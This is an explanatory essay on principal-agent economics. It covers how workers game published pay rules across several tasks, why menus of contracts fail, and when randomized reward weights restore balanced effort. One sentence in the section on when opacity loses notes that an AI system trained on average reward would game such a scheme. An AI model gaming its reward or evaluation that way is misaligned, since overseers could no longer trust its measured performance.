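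In Brown and colleagues' example, a principal has a delicate task and a perfunctory task to divide between two workers, each of whom is privately either a beginner or an expert. The principal wants to pay experts more, give the delicate task to an expert if there is one, and split both tasks between workers of equal skill. The principal asks both workers for their level and applies the rules below, which show what a worker gets and how much that is worth to a beginner and to an expert.

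| | The other worker reports "beginner" | The other worker reports "expert" |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker reports "beginner"** | Low pay, half of each task (beginner 2, expert 1) | Low pay, perfunctory task (beginner 4, expert 0) |
| **Worker reports "expert"** | High pay, delicate task (beginner 2, expert 2) | High pay, half of each task (beginner 4, expert 4) |

An expert always does better by reporting honestly. A beginner gets the same whatever it reports, but its report can change what its colleague gets. If two beginners both claim to be experts, each gets 4 instead of 2. If an expert works with a beginner who claims to be an expert, the expert gets 4 instead of 2 because they now share the delicate task. The workers can therefore cooperate at the principal's expense without any agreement that one of them might want to break. Following a 1985 result by Rafael Repullo, Brown and colleagues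 show that redesigning the rules cannot prevent this. Any mechanism that reliably gets the principal what it wants, whatever the workers believe about each other, also lets the workers reach the outcome they prefer.

The wording of the question can still make a difference. In the experiment, 159 people at Texas A&M University played the game for money in groups of two workers and one "staffer", who made no choices but lost money when workers misreported. Some workers chose between neutral labels, "Option A" and "Option B", while others had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert". Beginners reported honestly 20% of the time with neutral labels and 65% of the time with typed statements. With typed statements, the staffer's average earnings rose by $0.90 from $3.27, while the two workers together earned about $1.01 less.

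Brown and colleagues also tried a more conventional remedy. They let workers leave the question blank, under rules where a beginner who falsely claimed expertise could lose money if the other worker left it blank. With neutral labels, this lowered the rate of false claims among beginners by only 12 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Workers seldom left the question blank, so a false claim still carried almost no risk.

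These results come from a setting that favored honesty. The stakes were a few dollars, and a beginner who lied could raise only the other worker's earnings, yet about a third of the beginners' typed statements were false. A low-cost agent who faces the best two-type menu also gains nothing by lying, since it earns 400 from either contract. If the principal asked it to state its cost, a mild dislike of lying would be enough to make it tell the truth. The agent's dislike of lying would have to be much stronger if the principal relied on honesty to avoid paying any rent. The principal would then offer 2,400 for either 60 or 40 units, and a low-cost agent would give up 800 by telling the truth.

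## How does an agent game a published pay rule when a job has two parts?

An agent that has accepted a job can still choose which part of it to work on. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses American proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them to drill the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

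In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent divides effort among several tasks, and the principal pays for measured results. The agent raises effort on each task until the reward for one more unit of effort equals the cost of that unit. If two tasks draw on the same time or energy, more work on one makes work on the other costlier, so a higher reward for the first task leads the agent to put less effort into the second.

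Suppose the school can measure basic skills but not creative thinking, and the teacher teaches some creative thinking anyway because she enjoys it. Leaving risk aside, the best reward for a unit of basic skills is its value minus the value of the creative thinking it displaces. Say a unit of basic skills is worth 10 and a unit of creative thinking is worth 12. If each unit of basic skills displaces half a unit of creative thinking, the best reward is 10 − 6 = 4. If it displaces a whole unit, the best reward is 10 − 12 = −2, so the school would have to fine the teacher for good results. She could escape the fine by having her pupils do badly on purpose. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that when agents can freely lower their own measured performance, the best reward for a useful task may be zero, even if the principal can measure it perfectly.

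They use similar reasoning to explain why contracts for home renovation rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common. They assume that the builder will willingly do a certain amount of work for a fixed price, and that the job is worthless to the homeowner if the builder takes no care. The homeowner can't measure care. Under a fixed price, the builder has no reason to favour speed over care, so he is willing to divide his time as the homeowner wishes. With a bonus for speed, however small, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour spent on care, so he stops taking care. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder isn't risk averse.

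Holmstrom and Milgrom find a similar pattern in fast food. Franchisees kept at least 90% of their restaurants' sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. A franchisee owns the restaurant's long-term value and so has a reason to maintain it, but a manager on commission might let it run down to raise this year's sales. The evidence fits the model but doesn't prove it, since people who choose to buy a franchise may differ from people who choose a salary.

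The builder illustrates the equal compensation principle. An agent will work on two tasks only if their rewards are in the same proportion as their marginal costs, the cost to the agent of one more unit of each. If a unit of one task always costs the agent 1.5 times as much as a unit of the other, the principal must pay 1.5 times as much for it. If the principal pays any less, the agent does only the cheaper task, and if the principal pays any more, the agent does only the costlier one. To set pay this way, the principal has to know which task costs the agent more.

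### An analyst or a writer

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study a principal who doesn't know. To make their model concrete, let the job be a market study that needs both analysis and writing. The agent is equally likely to be an analyst, who finds the analysis cheap, or a writer, who finds the writing cheap, and only the agent knows which. If *e*₁ is the effort that goes into analysis and *e*₂ the effort that goes into writing, the private costs are:

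Analyst: ½(*e*₁ + λ*e*₂)²

Writer: ½(λ*e*₁ + *e*₂)²

Both sides know the number λ, which is at least 1 and measures how much harder the agent finds its costly task than its cheap one. When λ is 1.5, a unit of writing takes the analyst as much effort as 1.5 units of analysis. The expression in brackets is the agent's total effort, measured in units of its cheap task.

The principal wants a balanced study, because good analysis is of little use if nobody can follow it. Its benefit is

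(δ × smaller effort + larger effort) / (δ + 1)

If δ is 1, only the sum of the two efforts matters to the principal. If δ is 3, an extra unit of effort on the neglected task is worth three times as much to the principal as an extra unit on the other task. Whenever δ is greater than λ, splitting effort equally is best for the principal and agent together.

The principal can't see the agent's efforts. It sees a score for each task, which equals the effort plus a random error, and it pays a fixed sum plus a set rate for each point on each task. The scheme is transparent because the agent knows these rates when it chooses its efforts. *U.S. News* ranks American law schools by a published formula of this kind. Ederer and colleagues cite evidence that schools have raised their scores by cutting the number of full-time students and creating make-work jobs for their own graduates.

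Now let λ be 1.5 and δ be 3. A principal who knows that it has hired an analyst can pay 1 per unit for analysis and 1.5 per unit for writing. The analyst then earns 1 per unit of total effort on either task, and stops at a total effort of 1, where another unit would cost as much as it pays. The analyst is indifferent to how it splits that effort, and Ederer and colleagues assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. The analyst therefore puts 0.4 into each task, since 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.4 = 1, and the principal's benefit is 0.4. The writer does the same when the two rates are swapped.

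A principal who doesn't know the type might pay 1 for each task. The analyst would still earn 1 per unit of total effort from analysis but only 0.67 from writing, so it would put 1 into analysis and nothing into writing. The writer would do the reverse. The benefit would fall from 0.4 to 0.25, although the agent's effort cost would stay at 0.5. The random errors in the scores don't affect these choices, because under linear pay the agent bears the same risk however it divides its effort.

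### Why a menu of contracts fails

When the job was a single task, a menu of contracts could get the agent to reveal its cost in return for an information rent. For a two-part job, the obvious menu contains the two contracts the principal would use if it knew the agent's type. The analyst's contract pays 1 for analysis and 1.5 for writing, and the writer's contract pays 1.5 for analysis and 1 for writing.

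The analyst will choose the writer's contract. Under its own contract, it earns 1 for an effort cost of 0.5. Under the writer's contract, it can put the same effort into analysis alone and earn 1.5. It would choose to work even harder, putting 1.5 into analysis for pay of 2.25 and an effort cost of 1.125. That leaves it with 1.125 after effort costs, instead of 0.5 under its own contract. The writer likewise prefers the analyst's contract, because the higher rate needed to get one type to do the task it finds harder overpays the other type, which finds that task easier.

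Adding a fixed sum of 0.625 to the analyst's contract would make the analyst choose it, but would also increase the writer's preference for that contract over the writer's own from 0.625 to 1.25. In the single-task menu, only the low-cost agent wanted to pose as the other type. Here each type wants to pose as the other, and whatever the principal pays to stop one gives the other more reason to do it.

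Different rates don't help either. By the equal compensation principle, a menu that gets both types to do both tasks must pay each type 1.5 times as much for its costly task. Each contract is then worth more to the other type than to the type it is meant for, because the other type finds the better-paid task cheap. Suppose the writer gets no more from its own contract than the analyst gets from the analyst's. The writer would get more from the analyst's contract than the analyst does, so it gains by switching. If the analyst gets less, it switches for the same reason. At least one type therefore always takes the wrong contract and does only its cheap task.

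Ederer and colleagues use this argument to prove that, for any λ above 1, no menu of transparent linear contracts gets both types of agent to put effort into both tasks.

### The two best remaining menus

To compare profits, suppose each unit of benefit is worth 2.5 in money to the principal. If the principal knows the agent's type, its best choice is to pay at a rate of 1. The benefit of 0.4 is worth 1, and the principal pays 0.5 of that to cover the agent's effort and keeps the other 0.5. These figures leave out the cost of compensating the agent for risk.

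A principal who doesn't know an agent's type can give up on balanced effort and let each agent choose whether to be paid for analysis or for writing. Each type picks the task it finds easier and neglects the other. Neither type earns a rent, because neither gains by posing as the other. The best rate is 0.625, and the principal keeps about 0.195. If the same luck affects both scores, Ederer and colleagues' version of this menu also deducts part of the other task's score, which protects a risk-averse agent from some of that luck.

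The principal can instead get balanced work from only one type. Suppose it picks the writer and offers a contract that pays 1.5 times as much for analysis as for writing. The analyst also wants this contract, under which it would do only analysis. The principal must therefore leave the analyst as well off as the writer's contract would, whichever contract the analyst ends up with. This gives the analyst a rent of 0.625 when the rates are 1 for writing and 1.5 for analysis, so the principal lowers them to about 0.43 and 0.65, which cuts the rent to about 0.12.

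| Terms | Analyst's effort (analysis, writing) | Writer's effort (analysis, writing) | Analyst's rent | Principal's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type known | 0.40, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.40 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Each type paid for its cheap task | 0.63, 0 | 0, 0.63 | 0 | 0.195 |
| Balanced work from the writer only | 0.65, 0 | 0.17, 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.209 |

The third scheme is slightly better than the second, but both leave the principal with less than half of what it would earn if it knew the agent's type. If we ignore risk, the third scheme doesn't need a menu, since the principal can offer everyone the writer's contract. A separate contract for the analyst is useful when the agent is risk averse, because the analyst's pay then doesn't have to depend on a writing score that it does nothing to raise.

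The rent also makes the principal accept unbalanced work more often. If it knew the agent's type, it would want balanced work whenever δ exceeded 1.5. If it doesn't know, it seeks balance from even one type only when δ exceeds 2.75. A principal with a δ of 2 therefore wants balanced studies but does best to let every agent do half the job. Ederer and colleagues show that this threshold rises with the agent's risk aversion and the size of the errors in the scores.

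### Why a tiny difference in costs does so much damage

In this model, the principal's profit drops abruptly as soon as λ exceeds 1, even if the analyst finds writing only slightly harder than analysis. With δ at 3, the principal earns 0.78 when λ is exactly 1 and about 0.44 when λ is 1.001.

When λ is 1, there is only one type of agent, and equal rates leave it indifferent about how to split its effort, so it divides the effort equally. When λ is 1.001, equal rates would lead both types to drop their costly task. The principal can restore one type's indifference by paying 1.001 times as much for its costly task, but the other type then has even more reason to do only its cheap task. Half of all agents therefore deliver half a study, however close λ is to 1. If the principal knew each agent's type, it could adjust the rates to fit, and its profit would fall smoothly as λ rose.

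Because of the same sensitivity, the principal needs an accurate estimate of λ. Suppose it offers the writer 1.5 times as much for analysis as for writing, but the writer's λ is really 1.45. Analysis then pays slightly better for the same effort, so the writer stops writing. If λ is really 1.55, the writer stops doing analysis. *Multitask principal-agent problems* (Bond and Gomes, 2009) describes a similar weakness in a different model. It calls the best contracts in that model "fragile" because small changes in circumstances can make the agent's effort collapse.

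The model's agent abandons half a job over a difference of one part in a thousand, which people don't usually do. It does so because a unit of effort on one task is a perfect substitute for a fixed amount on the other, and because it never tires of one task in particular. Ederer and colleagues relax this with a number *s* that measures how far effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (the original model). Their proof that menus fail still holds as long as *s* × λ is at least 1. With λ at 1.5, *s* can be as low as 0.67, so menus can fail without perfect substitution when the difference in costs is large.

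With λ close to 1, however, *s* must also be close to 1. If *s* is 0.9 and the pay for each task is 1, the agent puts 0.53 into each task when λ is 1. When λ is 1.05, it puts 0.75 into the lower-cost task and 0.26 into the higher-cost one. A 5% difference in costs still shifts a lot of effort, but the change is gradual, and the agent still does some of the higher-cost work. The abrupt drop is therefore best read as a limiting case.

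### Ties and split jobs

Balanced work also depends on the assumption that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. In the single-task menu, the principal could break the tie by paying slightly more, but here a higher rate for the costly task would lead the agent to do only that task. If indifferent agents did only their cheap task, the third scheme in the table would lose its advantage, and the principal could do no better than 0.195. Ederer and colleagues make the assumption that favours transparent schemes because they want to know whether keeping the weights uncertain can beat those schemes.

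They also assume that the principal can't split the job between two agents because coordinating them would be too hard. If it could, an agent with only one task would have nowhere to shift its effort. An agent paid 1 per unit for the analysis alone would put in 1 unit if it were an analyst and 0.44 if it were a writer. The principal would still have to leave the analyst a rent, as in any single-task contract, but both halves of the study would get done.

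Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend splitting jobs even between identical workers. In their model, the principal should give one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure and strong incentives, and give the other worker the remaining tasks and weaker incentives. The school could have one teacher for basic skills and another for creative thinking.

Splitting the job between agents also has drawbacks. Balmaceda (2014), in *Optimal Task Assignments*, finds that the principal can obtain any mix of efforts from separate agents. A single agent can supply only some of those mixes, but the principal pays less for them. Corts (2007) describes a firm with two customers, where one worker sells to both and the other looks after both. If the firm pays each worker according to sales to both customers, each worker's pay depends on more measures and on the other's efforts, which risk-averse workers dislike.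 Some jobs can't be split, such as translation, where speed and accuracy come from the same person doing the same work.

### Paying for the weaker result

The assumption that pay is linear matters most. Holmstrom and Milgrom defend it with their earlier finding that the best contract pays a fixed rate on the final total if the agent works steadily over a period and can see its results accumulate. A bonus for passing a threshold gives the agent a reason to ease off once it is sure of passing. But the finding assumes that the agent has no private knowledge when it signs, so it doesn't show that linear pay is best when the principal can't tell the analyst from the writer.

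A simple non-linear rule does much better in the example. Suppose the principal pays 2.5 per unit of whichever score is lower. If the scores contain no errors, neither type gains from raising one score above the other, so both types put 0.4 into each task. The principal gets the benefit of 0.4 from either type without offering a menu or paying a rent, as if it knew the type.

Errors in the scores make this rule less effective, but it still works. Suppose the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of 0.4, which is large compared with the efforts. The agent can't be sure which score will be lower, so it puts more effort into the task it finds easier, 0.46 against 0.36 for the other. The benefit is about 0.385, and if the agent isn't risk averse, the principal keeps 0.46, against 0.209 under the best linear menu. Menus therefore fail because their pay is linear, and publishing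 the rule isn't enough to cause that failure.

Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that complex non-linear contracts could do better than linear ones, but object that they are hard to design and hard for agents to understand. They cite an experiment by Johannes Abeler and Simon Jäger in which people facing complex incentives chose efforts further from the ones that would have paid them most. This objection hardly applies to a rule as short as "the lower score counts", but that rule has other weaknesses. A risk-averse agent will want compensation for being paid on the worse of two noisy scores. The two scores also have to be comparable. If the marker is known to add 0.3 to every writing score, the agent can put that much less effort into writing. Under linear pay, generous marking wouldn't affect the agent's effort, and the principal could make up for it by lowering the fixed sum.

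MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, reach a similar remedy from a different model. Their agent also has private knowledge of its preferences and treats the tasks as substitutes, while the principal needs both. But each task either succeeds or fails, which lets MacDonald and Marx work out the best contract of any form. They find that this contract must make the tasks complements for the agent, so that success at one makes success at the other more valuable, with large rewards only for success at several tasks. Ederer and colleagues report that, in this model, the more the principal needs the tasks together, the more strongly the contract should link them.

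In the market study, suppose that the chance of success at each task equals the effort put into it, and that the agent has a total effort of 1 to spend. If the principal pays the same for each success separately, the analyst does only analysis. If the principal pays only when both tasks succeed, doing only analysis earns nothing, so the analyst does best by spending half its total effort on each task, which means 0.5 units of analysis and 0.33 units of writing. The writer does the reverse under the same contract. By the earlier formula, the principal's benefit rises from 0.25 to 0.375.

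MacDonald and Marx also find that the best pay typically doesn't always rise with performance, so an agent may earn less for one success than for none. An agent that puts all its effort into the task it finds easier would usually succeed only at that task, so paying less for a single success discourages it from neglecting the other. But the lower pay also gives an agent that expects to fail at one task a reason to spoil the other, as the teacher might do to avoid a fine for good results.

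Joint rewards are risky too. In the market study, an analyst who follows its best plan succeeds at both tasks only one time in six, so a risk-averse analyst would want much higher average pay than under separate rewards. The principal must also be able to check both tasks, so a school that can't measure creative thinking can't pay its teachers for achieving it together with good test scores.

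## Does keeping the reward weights uncertain stop the gaming?

The analyst drops the writing because it knows in advance what each score will earn. In 1830 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham proposed withholding this kind of knowledge from civil service candidates. In a passage that Ederer and colleagues quote, he argued that candidates who don't know what part of the field the exam will cover must prepare all of it, "making aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part".

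Bevan and Hood (2004), in *Targets, inspections, and transparency*, made the same case for English hospitals. The government was giving each organisation in the National Health Service a star rating based on targets. In the first two years, managers knew the government's priorities, but they didn't know exactly how it would measure them until about a week before publication. In the third year, a new inspectorate published the list of targets in advance, and some people wanted the full formula before the year began. Bevan and Hood thought this would make gaming easier. They retell the probably apocryphal story of a Soviet nail factory that made only enormous nails because its target was in tonnes. Their remedy is to leave the manager unsure whether the planners will measure output by weight or by number.

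The editorial favours only a limited amount of unpredictability. Announcing an inspection can prompt an organisation to review itself usefully, and managers who find their world too unpredictable may stop planning and treat the rating as a lottery. The editorial doesn't work out when a manager facing two possible targets would work on both instead of betting on the easier one.

### A coin toss between two pay rules

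Ederer and colleagues answer this question for their two-task model. They study an opaque scheme called ex ante randomization. The principal promises that a fair coin toss after the work will decide which task it pays at a rate of β per point and which at *k*β, where *k* is between −1 and 1. If *k* is close to 1, the toss hardly matters. If *k* is 0, only one task affects pay, and if *k* is negative, the agent loses money for every point on the other task. The principal also pays a fixed sum, just large enough for the agent to accept.

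Suppose β is 1 and *k* is 0, so a coin flip decides whether the market study pays 1 per point on the analysis or on the writing. An agent that cares only about its average pay expects 0.5 per point on each and does only the task it finds easier, as it would under published equal rates. A risk-averse analyst would get only the fixed sum if it did no writing and the coin landed on writing, so it does some writing to insure against that outcome.

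Let *u* be the agent's effort on its cheap task and *v* its effort on its costly task, which is λ times as hard. When the agent works on both, its total effort is

*u* + λ*v* = β(1 + *k*)/(1 + λ)

One more unit on both tasks earns β(1 + *k*) whichever way the coin falls, and costs the agent (1 + λ) times its total effort, so the agent stops where the two are equal. Risk aversion doesn't affect the total. It affects the gap between the efforts:

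exp[*r*β(1 − *k*)(*u* − *v*)] = (λ − *k*)/(1 − *k*λ)

Here *r* measures risk aversion. An agent with an *r* of 4 would accept a certain 0.14 in place of a coin toss that pays 0.5 or nothing.

The second equation is easiest to follow when β is 1 and *k* is 0. The agent then ends up poorer by *u* − *v* if the coin picks the costly task than if it picks the other task, so an extra unit of pay is worth exp[*r*(*u* − *v*)] times as much to the agent in that outcome. Writing pays the analyst only in the poorer outcome, and when λ is 1.5, a unit of writing costs 1.5 times as much as a unit of analysis. The analyst therefore shifts effort into writing until money is worth 1.5 times as much in the poorer outcome as in the other.

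When *r* is 4, the gap is ln(1.5)/4, or about 0.10, and total effort is 1/2.5, or 0.4. The agent puts about 0.22 into its cheap task and 0.12 into its costly one. With published equal rates, the principal would get the same total effort by paying 0.4 per point on each task, but the agent would put 0.4 into its cheap task and nothing into the other. The effort costs the agent 0.08 in both cases. If δ is 3, the principal's benefit is about 0.145 with the coin toss and 0.10 with the published rates.

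### What the extra risk costs

The coin toss makes the agent's pay vary by 0.10, and the agent wants only about 0.005 more in average pay to accept that risk.

Errors in the scores cost the principal more under the toss than under equal rates. With equal rates, the errors in the two scores partly cancel, but when the principal pays for only one score, all of that score's error goes into the agent's pay. If the errors are independent with variance σ², compensating the agent for them costs 2σ² under the toss and 0.64σ² under equal rates. With a standard deviation of 0.14, or a variance of 0.02, those costs are 0.04 and 0.013. If each unit of benefit is again worth 2.5 to the principal, the more balanced study is worth 0.11 more, while the added risk costs 0.03.

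The principal can adjust *k* to get more balance or less risk. In the table below, total effort stays at 0.4 and the errors are the same.

| Pay rule | Effort on cheap task | Effort on costly task | Cost of risk | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss, *k* = −0.5, β = 2 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Toss, *k* = 0, β = 1 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Toss, *k* = 0.2, β = 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
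| Published rates of 0.4 each | 0.40 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

With a *k* of −0.5, the agent balances its work almost perfectly, but the high rates magnify the errors so much that the principal would do better with published equal rates. Ederer and colleagues show that the best *k* is lower when the principal cares more about balance and when the errors are small or tend to move together. It is also lower when the principal wants less total effort. If the cost of the errors stays the same, a less risk-averse agent needs a lower *k*, because only a bigger gamble will make that agent insure itself.

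A menu of published linear contracts can do better than equal published rates, so the next table compares the best coin toss with the best such menu. The principal chooses the rates freely in both cases.

| Terms | Errors close to 0 | Standard deviation 0.14 | Standard deviation 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type known | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Best menu of published linear contracts | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
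| Best coin toss | just under 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.11 |

The toss performs much better when the scores are accurate but worse when they are poor. In this example, the two options perform equally well at a standard deviation of about 0.25, which is large compared with efforts of 0.2 or 0.3.

### When opacity loses

For any coin toss, the principal can publish a linear contract that gets the same total effort at a lower cost of risk, but it would need to know the agent's type to get balanced effort from such a contract too. The toss can therefore be better only if it improves the balance, and Ederer and colleagues prove that it is worse whenever it can't do that or the improvement isn't worth having.

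If the principal knows which task the agent finds costly, it can simply pay more for that task. If the agent finds both tasks equally costly, it is willing to split its effort evenly at equal rates, and the toss only adds risk. If δ is no greater than λ, balanced work isn't worth the extra effort.

The toss also fails when the agent isn't risk-averse enough. With β at 1 and *k* at 0, the analyst stops writing once *r* falls to about 1. A large firm with hundreds of contracts may care little about the risk in any one of them, and an AI system trained on average reward may have no reason to insure itself. Such agents would game the toss as they would a published average.

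No amount of risk aversion can help when effort changes only the chance of success, as in MacDonald and Marx's model. Suppose the principal tosses a coin to choose a task and pays a bonus if that task succeeded. The agent's chance of a bonus is then the average of its two chances of success. Because there are only two possible payments, the agent can do better only by raising that average, and the easiest way to raise it is to work on the task it finds easier.

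### When opacity nearly removes the loss

Ederer and colleagues identify three limiting cases in which the principal can randomize the reward weights in a well-chosen way and earn almost as much as it would if it knew the agent's type, provided that balanced work is worth having.

One case is an agent with only a slight preference between the tasks. Such an agent loses almost nothing by balancing its effort, so a little uncertainty is enough to make it do so. The principal can therefore set *k* just below 1 and spread the errors over both scores. Published contracts lost almost half the principal's profit in this case, while a coin toss would keep almost all of it.

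Another case is an extremely risk-averse agent with extremely accurate scores. The agent balances its effort almost perfectly as long as *k* is below 1/λ, so the principal sets *k* just under that limit. In the last case, the errors in the two scores are either tiny or almost identical. Paying for both scores then does little to reduce the risk, so the principal can set *k* close to −1, rewarding one task and penalising the other almost as heavily.

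These proofs cover extreme cases, and Ederer and colleagues use numerical calculations for the cases in between. With an *r* of 4, a variance of 0.02 and independent errors, the toss beats every published linear menu when δ is high enough and λ is not too large. It does so in a wider range of cases if they double *r* and halve the variance, or raise the correlation between the errors from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.9. For any λ, the toss beats the menus above some level of risk aversion, but that level rises with λ because an agent that strongly dislikes half the job needs a strong incentive to do it.

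Small mistakes about λ, which ruin a published contract, also do little harm under the toss. With β at 1 and *k* at 0, the agent's effort on its costly task under the toss would be about 0.12 if λ were 1.5 as expected, about 0.13 if it were 1.45, and about 0.11 if it were 1.55.

### Choosing the weights later

So far the principal has had to keep a promise to toss a fair coin. Ederer and colleagues find the same outcome when the principal makes no promise and chooses its odds while the agent is choosing its effort. If both types expected analysis to be the better-paid task, they would shift effort towards it, and the principal would then save money by giving the higher rate to writing. Neither side wants to change its choice only when the odds are even.

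In a 2014 version of the paper, Ederer and colleagues let the principal see both scores before choosing which of the two pay rules to apply, which they call ex post discretion. This gives the agent a second reason to balance its effort, because a high score on one task makes the principal less likely to choose to reward that task. They find that the agent also bears less risk, and that the principal earns at least as much as it would from the toss.

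But a principal that picks the cheaper rule will always give the higher rate to the lower score, so the agent knows exactly how its pay will depend on its scores, and keeping the rule secret adds nothing. If *k* is 0, ex post discretion means that only the lower score counts, a rule the principal could have published in advance. With a standard deviation of 0.14, that rule earns the principal about 0.35 in the example, against 0.31 for the best coin toss.

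Ederer and colleagues concede that if any contract is allowed, however complicated, some published contract beats every coin toss. After seeing the scores, the principal could skip the toss and pay the guaranteed sum that the agent would have accepted in its place. The agent would be just as well off for every choice of effort, so it would make the same choice, and the principal would no longer have to pay it extra for bearing the risk. In the example with β at 1 and *k* at 0, this would raise the profit from 0.24 to about 0.26.

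Their objection that complicated contracts are hard to understand applies to the certain-sum contract, which is a curved function of both scores and requires the principal to know *r* exactly. It doesn't apply to the rule "the lower score counts". The coin toss also needs comparable scores as much as that rule does. If the marker adds 0.3 to every writing score, the analyst is already insured against the coin picking writing, and stops working on the writing.

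The coin toss is easier to justify when measurement is expensive. To base pay on the lower score, the principal has to mark both halves of every study. With a *k* of 0, it can toss the coin before marking and mark only the half that counts. Similarly, economists who run experiments often pay participants for one round chosen at random, which encourages them to concentrate in every round while keeping the total cost modest.

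Ederer and colleagues extend the model to a job with many tasks, where the principal pays for only a randomly chosen subset. Like lowering *k*, rewarding fewer tasks makes the agent's effort more balanced but exposes the agent to more risk. If each agent finds one of ten tasks 1.5 times as costly as the others, it will leave that task undone unless the principal rewards fewer than seven tasks.

### Fairness and trust

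Two agents can do identical work under the toss and get different pay. The model leaves out any resentment this causes, since its agents care only about their own pay and effort. The toss doesn't affect an agent's pay if its two scores are equal, so the agent can reduce the role of luck by doing balanced work. In the example, the toss moves pay 0.05 above or below its average, while errors in the scores typically move it by 0.14. Workers may still object more to a deliberate coin toss than to an accidental scoring error, and an employer who had to pay them extra for that would lose some of the gain.

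The agent must also believe that the weights are uncertain. If it suspects that the principal will look at the scores before choosing, it has even more reason to balance its effort. A principal known to favour one task has a bigger problem. Ederer and colleagues show that when the odds lean towards the task an agent prefers, the agent has less reason to insure itself and balances its effort less. If waiting times have decided a hospital's rating three years running, its manager has good reason to expect the same again and focus on them, whatever the ministry says about uncertainty.

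### Announcing the topics of a test

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) compares pupils deciding what to study with drivers deciding whether to speed, and shows that exams with undisclosed questions can also work when agents are not risk-averse. In this model, agents have no private information and the test can cover only some of the topics.

Suppose a course has ten topics, the exam covers two of them, and knowing a tested topic is worth 10 to a pupil. If the teacher announces the two topics, any pupil who can learn a topic at a cost below 10 will learn those two and ignore the rest. If the teacher keeps them secret, each topic has a one in five chance of appearing and is worth 2 on average. A pupil who can learn each topic at a cost of 1 now learns all ten, while a pupil whose cost is 5 per topic learns nothing.

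Lazear therefore recommends telling pupils who find learning hard exactly what is required, and giving abler pupils a vaguer standard. No single policy works well for a class with both kinds of pupil. The example also suggests why the fatalism that Bevan and Hood feared could arise, because when a reward is spread over too many possible targets, working on any one of them may not be worthwhile.

Uncertainty spreads effort here because the cost of learning one topic doesn't depend on how many others the pupil has learned, so each topic is worth learning if its average reward covers its cost. In the market study, work on analysis raises the cost of writing, so an agent that considered only average rewards would still drop its costly task.

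### Keeping quiet about other things

The principal may also know facts about the job that the agent doesn't. Jehiel (2015), in *On Transparency in Organizations*, studies when the principal should commit to withholding some of them. He finds that if a fully informed agent would act the same way in several situations, the principal can generally do better than disclose everything. The agent often has more incentive than it needs in some of those situations, and withholding information lets the principal use the excess to offset too little incentive in other situations.

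Jehiel's summary, *Transparency in organization*, applies this to a principal who knows how difficult a task is and how well it can be monitored. Suppose a warehouse manager knows both facts about tonight's stocktaking. Careful work costs the worker 2 if the job is easy and 6 if it is hard. Careless work brings average penalties of 8 if monitoring is good and 4 if it is poor. The four combinations are equally likely.

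A worker who knows how hard the job is and how good the monitoring is works carefully in three of the four cases and is careless when the job is hard and monitoring is poor. A worker who knows neither expects careful work to cost 4 and careless work to cost 6, so he is always careful. But if the average penalty were below 4, the uninformed worker would always be careless, and the manager would do better to tell him when the job is easy.

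The manager in this example hides existing facts, while the principal in Ederer and colleagues' model creates uncertainty where there was none. The manager's silence in Jehiel's model works even if the worker doesn't mind risk, but only if the worker doesn't find out the truth some other way, and someone who has done the stocktaking for years will recognize a hard night.

### Evidence from school tests

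None of these works on opacity tests random or hidden weights in an experiment. Their case for opacity is based on theory, calculation and the experience of regulators. The size of the gains in the tables above depends on the assumed risk aversion and errors.

There is some evidence that people direct their effort toward what they can predict will be tested. *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (2014) examined American state tests under the No Child Left Behind Act, which made schools answerable for their pupils' results. Pupils did better on questions about standards that had made up a larger share of earlier tests, which suggests that teachers had concentrated on those standards. This would be expected if teachers could work out the weights from past tests, even without a published formula.

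The comparison uses real tests, and nobody chose at random which standards would be common or rare. Some of the frequently tested standards may have been easier, or so basic that teachers would have spent more time on them anyway. Even if teachers did follow the past papers, we can't tell from the result what they would have done with an unpredictable test. They might have covered the whole syllabus, as Bentham expected, or given up on the parts that were hardest to teach.

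## How should tasks be shared out when pay does not depend on the task?

Uncertain weights can change an agent's effort only if the scores affect its pay. A nurse, a court clerk or a social worker usually earns the same salary whichever tasks come up, so colleagues differ in the work they do. An employer who can't pay extra for hard tasks can still decide who gets which task, who may choose, and who gets a rest afterwards.

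### Free choice from a common pool

The simplest arrangement is a shared list from which workers take whichever tasks they like. *Task Allocation in Networks* (Bloch, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) studies a project that is complete only when every task on the list is done. Everyone knows who can do what. A task is "hard" if few workers can do it, but it takes them no longer than any other task. Each completed task earns the same reward, and if several workers try the same task separately, the first to finish gets the reward.

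Suppose there are two tasks and five workers. All five can do the easy task, but only two can do the hard one. A worker alone needs ten days on average for either task, so five workers trying the same task get it done in two days on average, while two workers get it done in five days on average.

A planner would put the two versatile workers on the hard task and the other three on the easy one. The first task is finished after two days on average. With probability 0.4 it is the hard task, and all five workers then finish the easy one in another two days on average. Otherwise it is the easy task, and the two workers who can do the hard one need five more days on average. The expected length of the project is therefore 2 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.8 days.

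If the versatile workers can choose, they start on the easy task. Whichever task they pick, each has a one in five chance of being the next to finish a task. But if the easy task is finished first, only two people can compete for the hard one, whereas if the hard task is finished first, all five can compete for the easy one. Each versatile worker therefore gains by saving the hard task for last, whatever the other does. The project now takes 2 + 5 = 7 days, about a fifth longer. Bloch and colleagues show that this is the largest possible delay with two tasks. With more tasks the delay can grow, but at most in proportion to the number of tasks.

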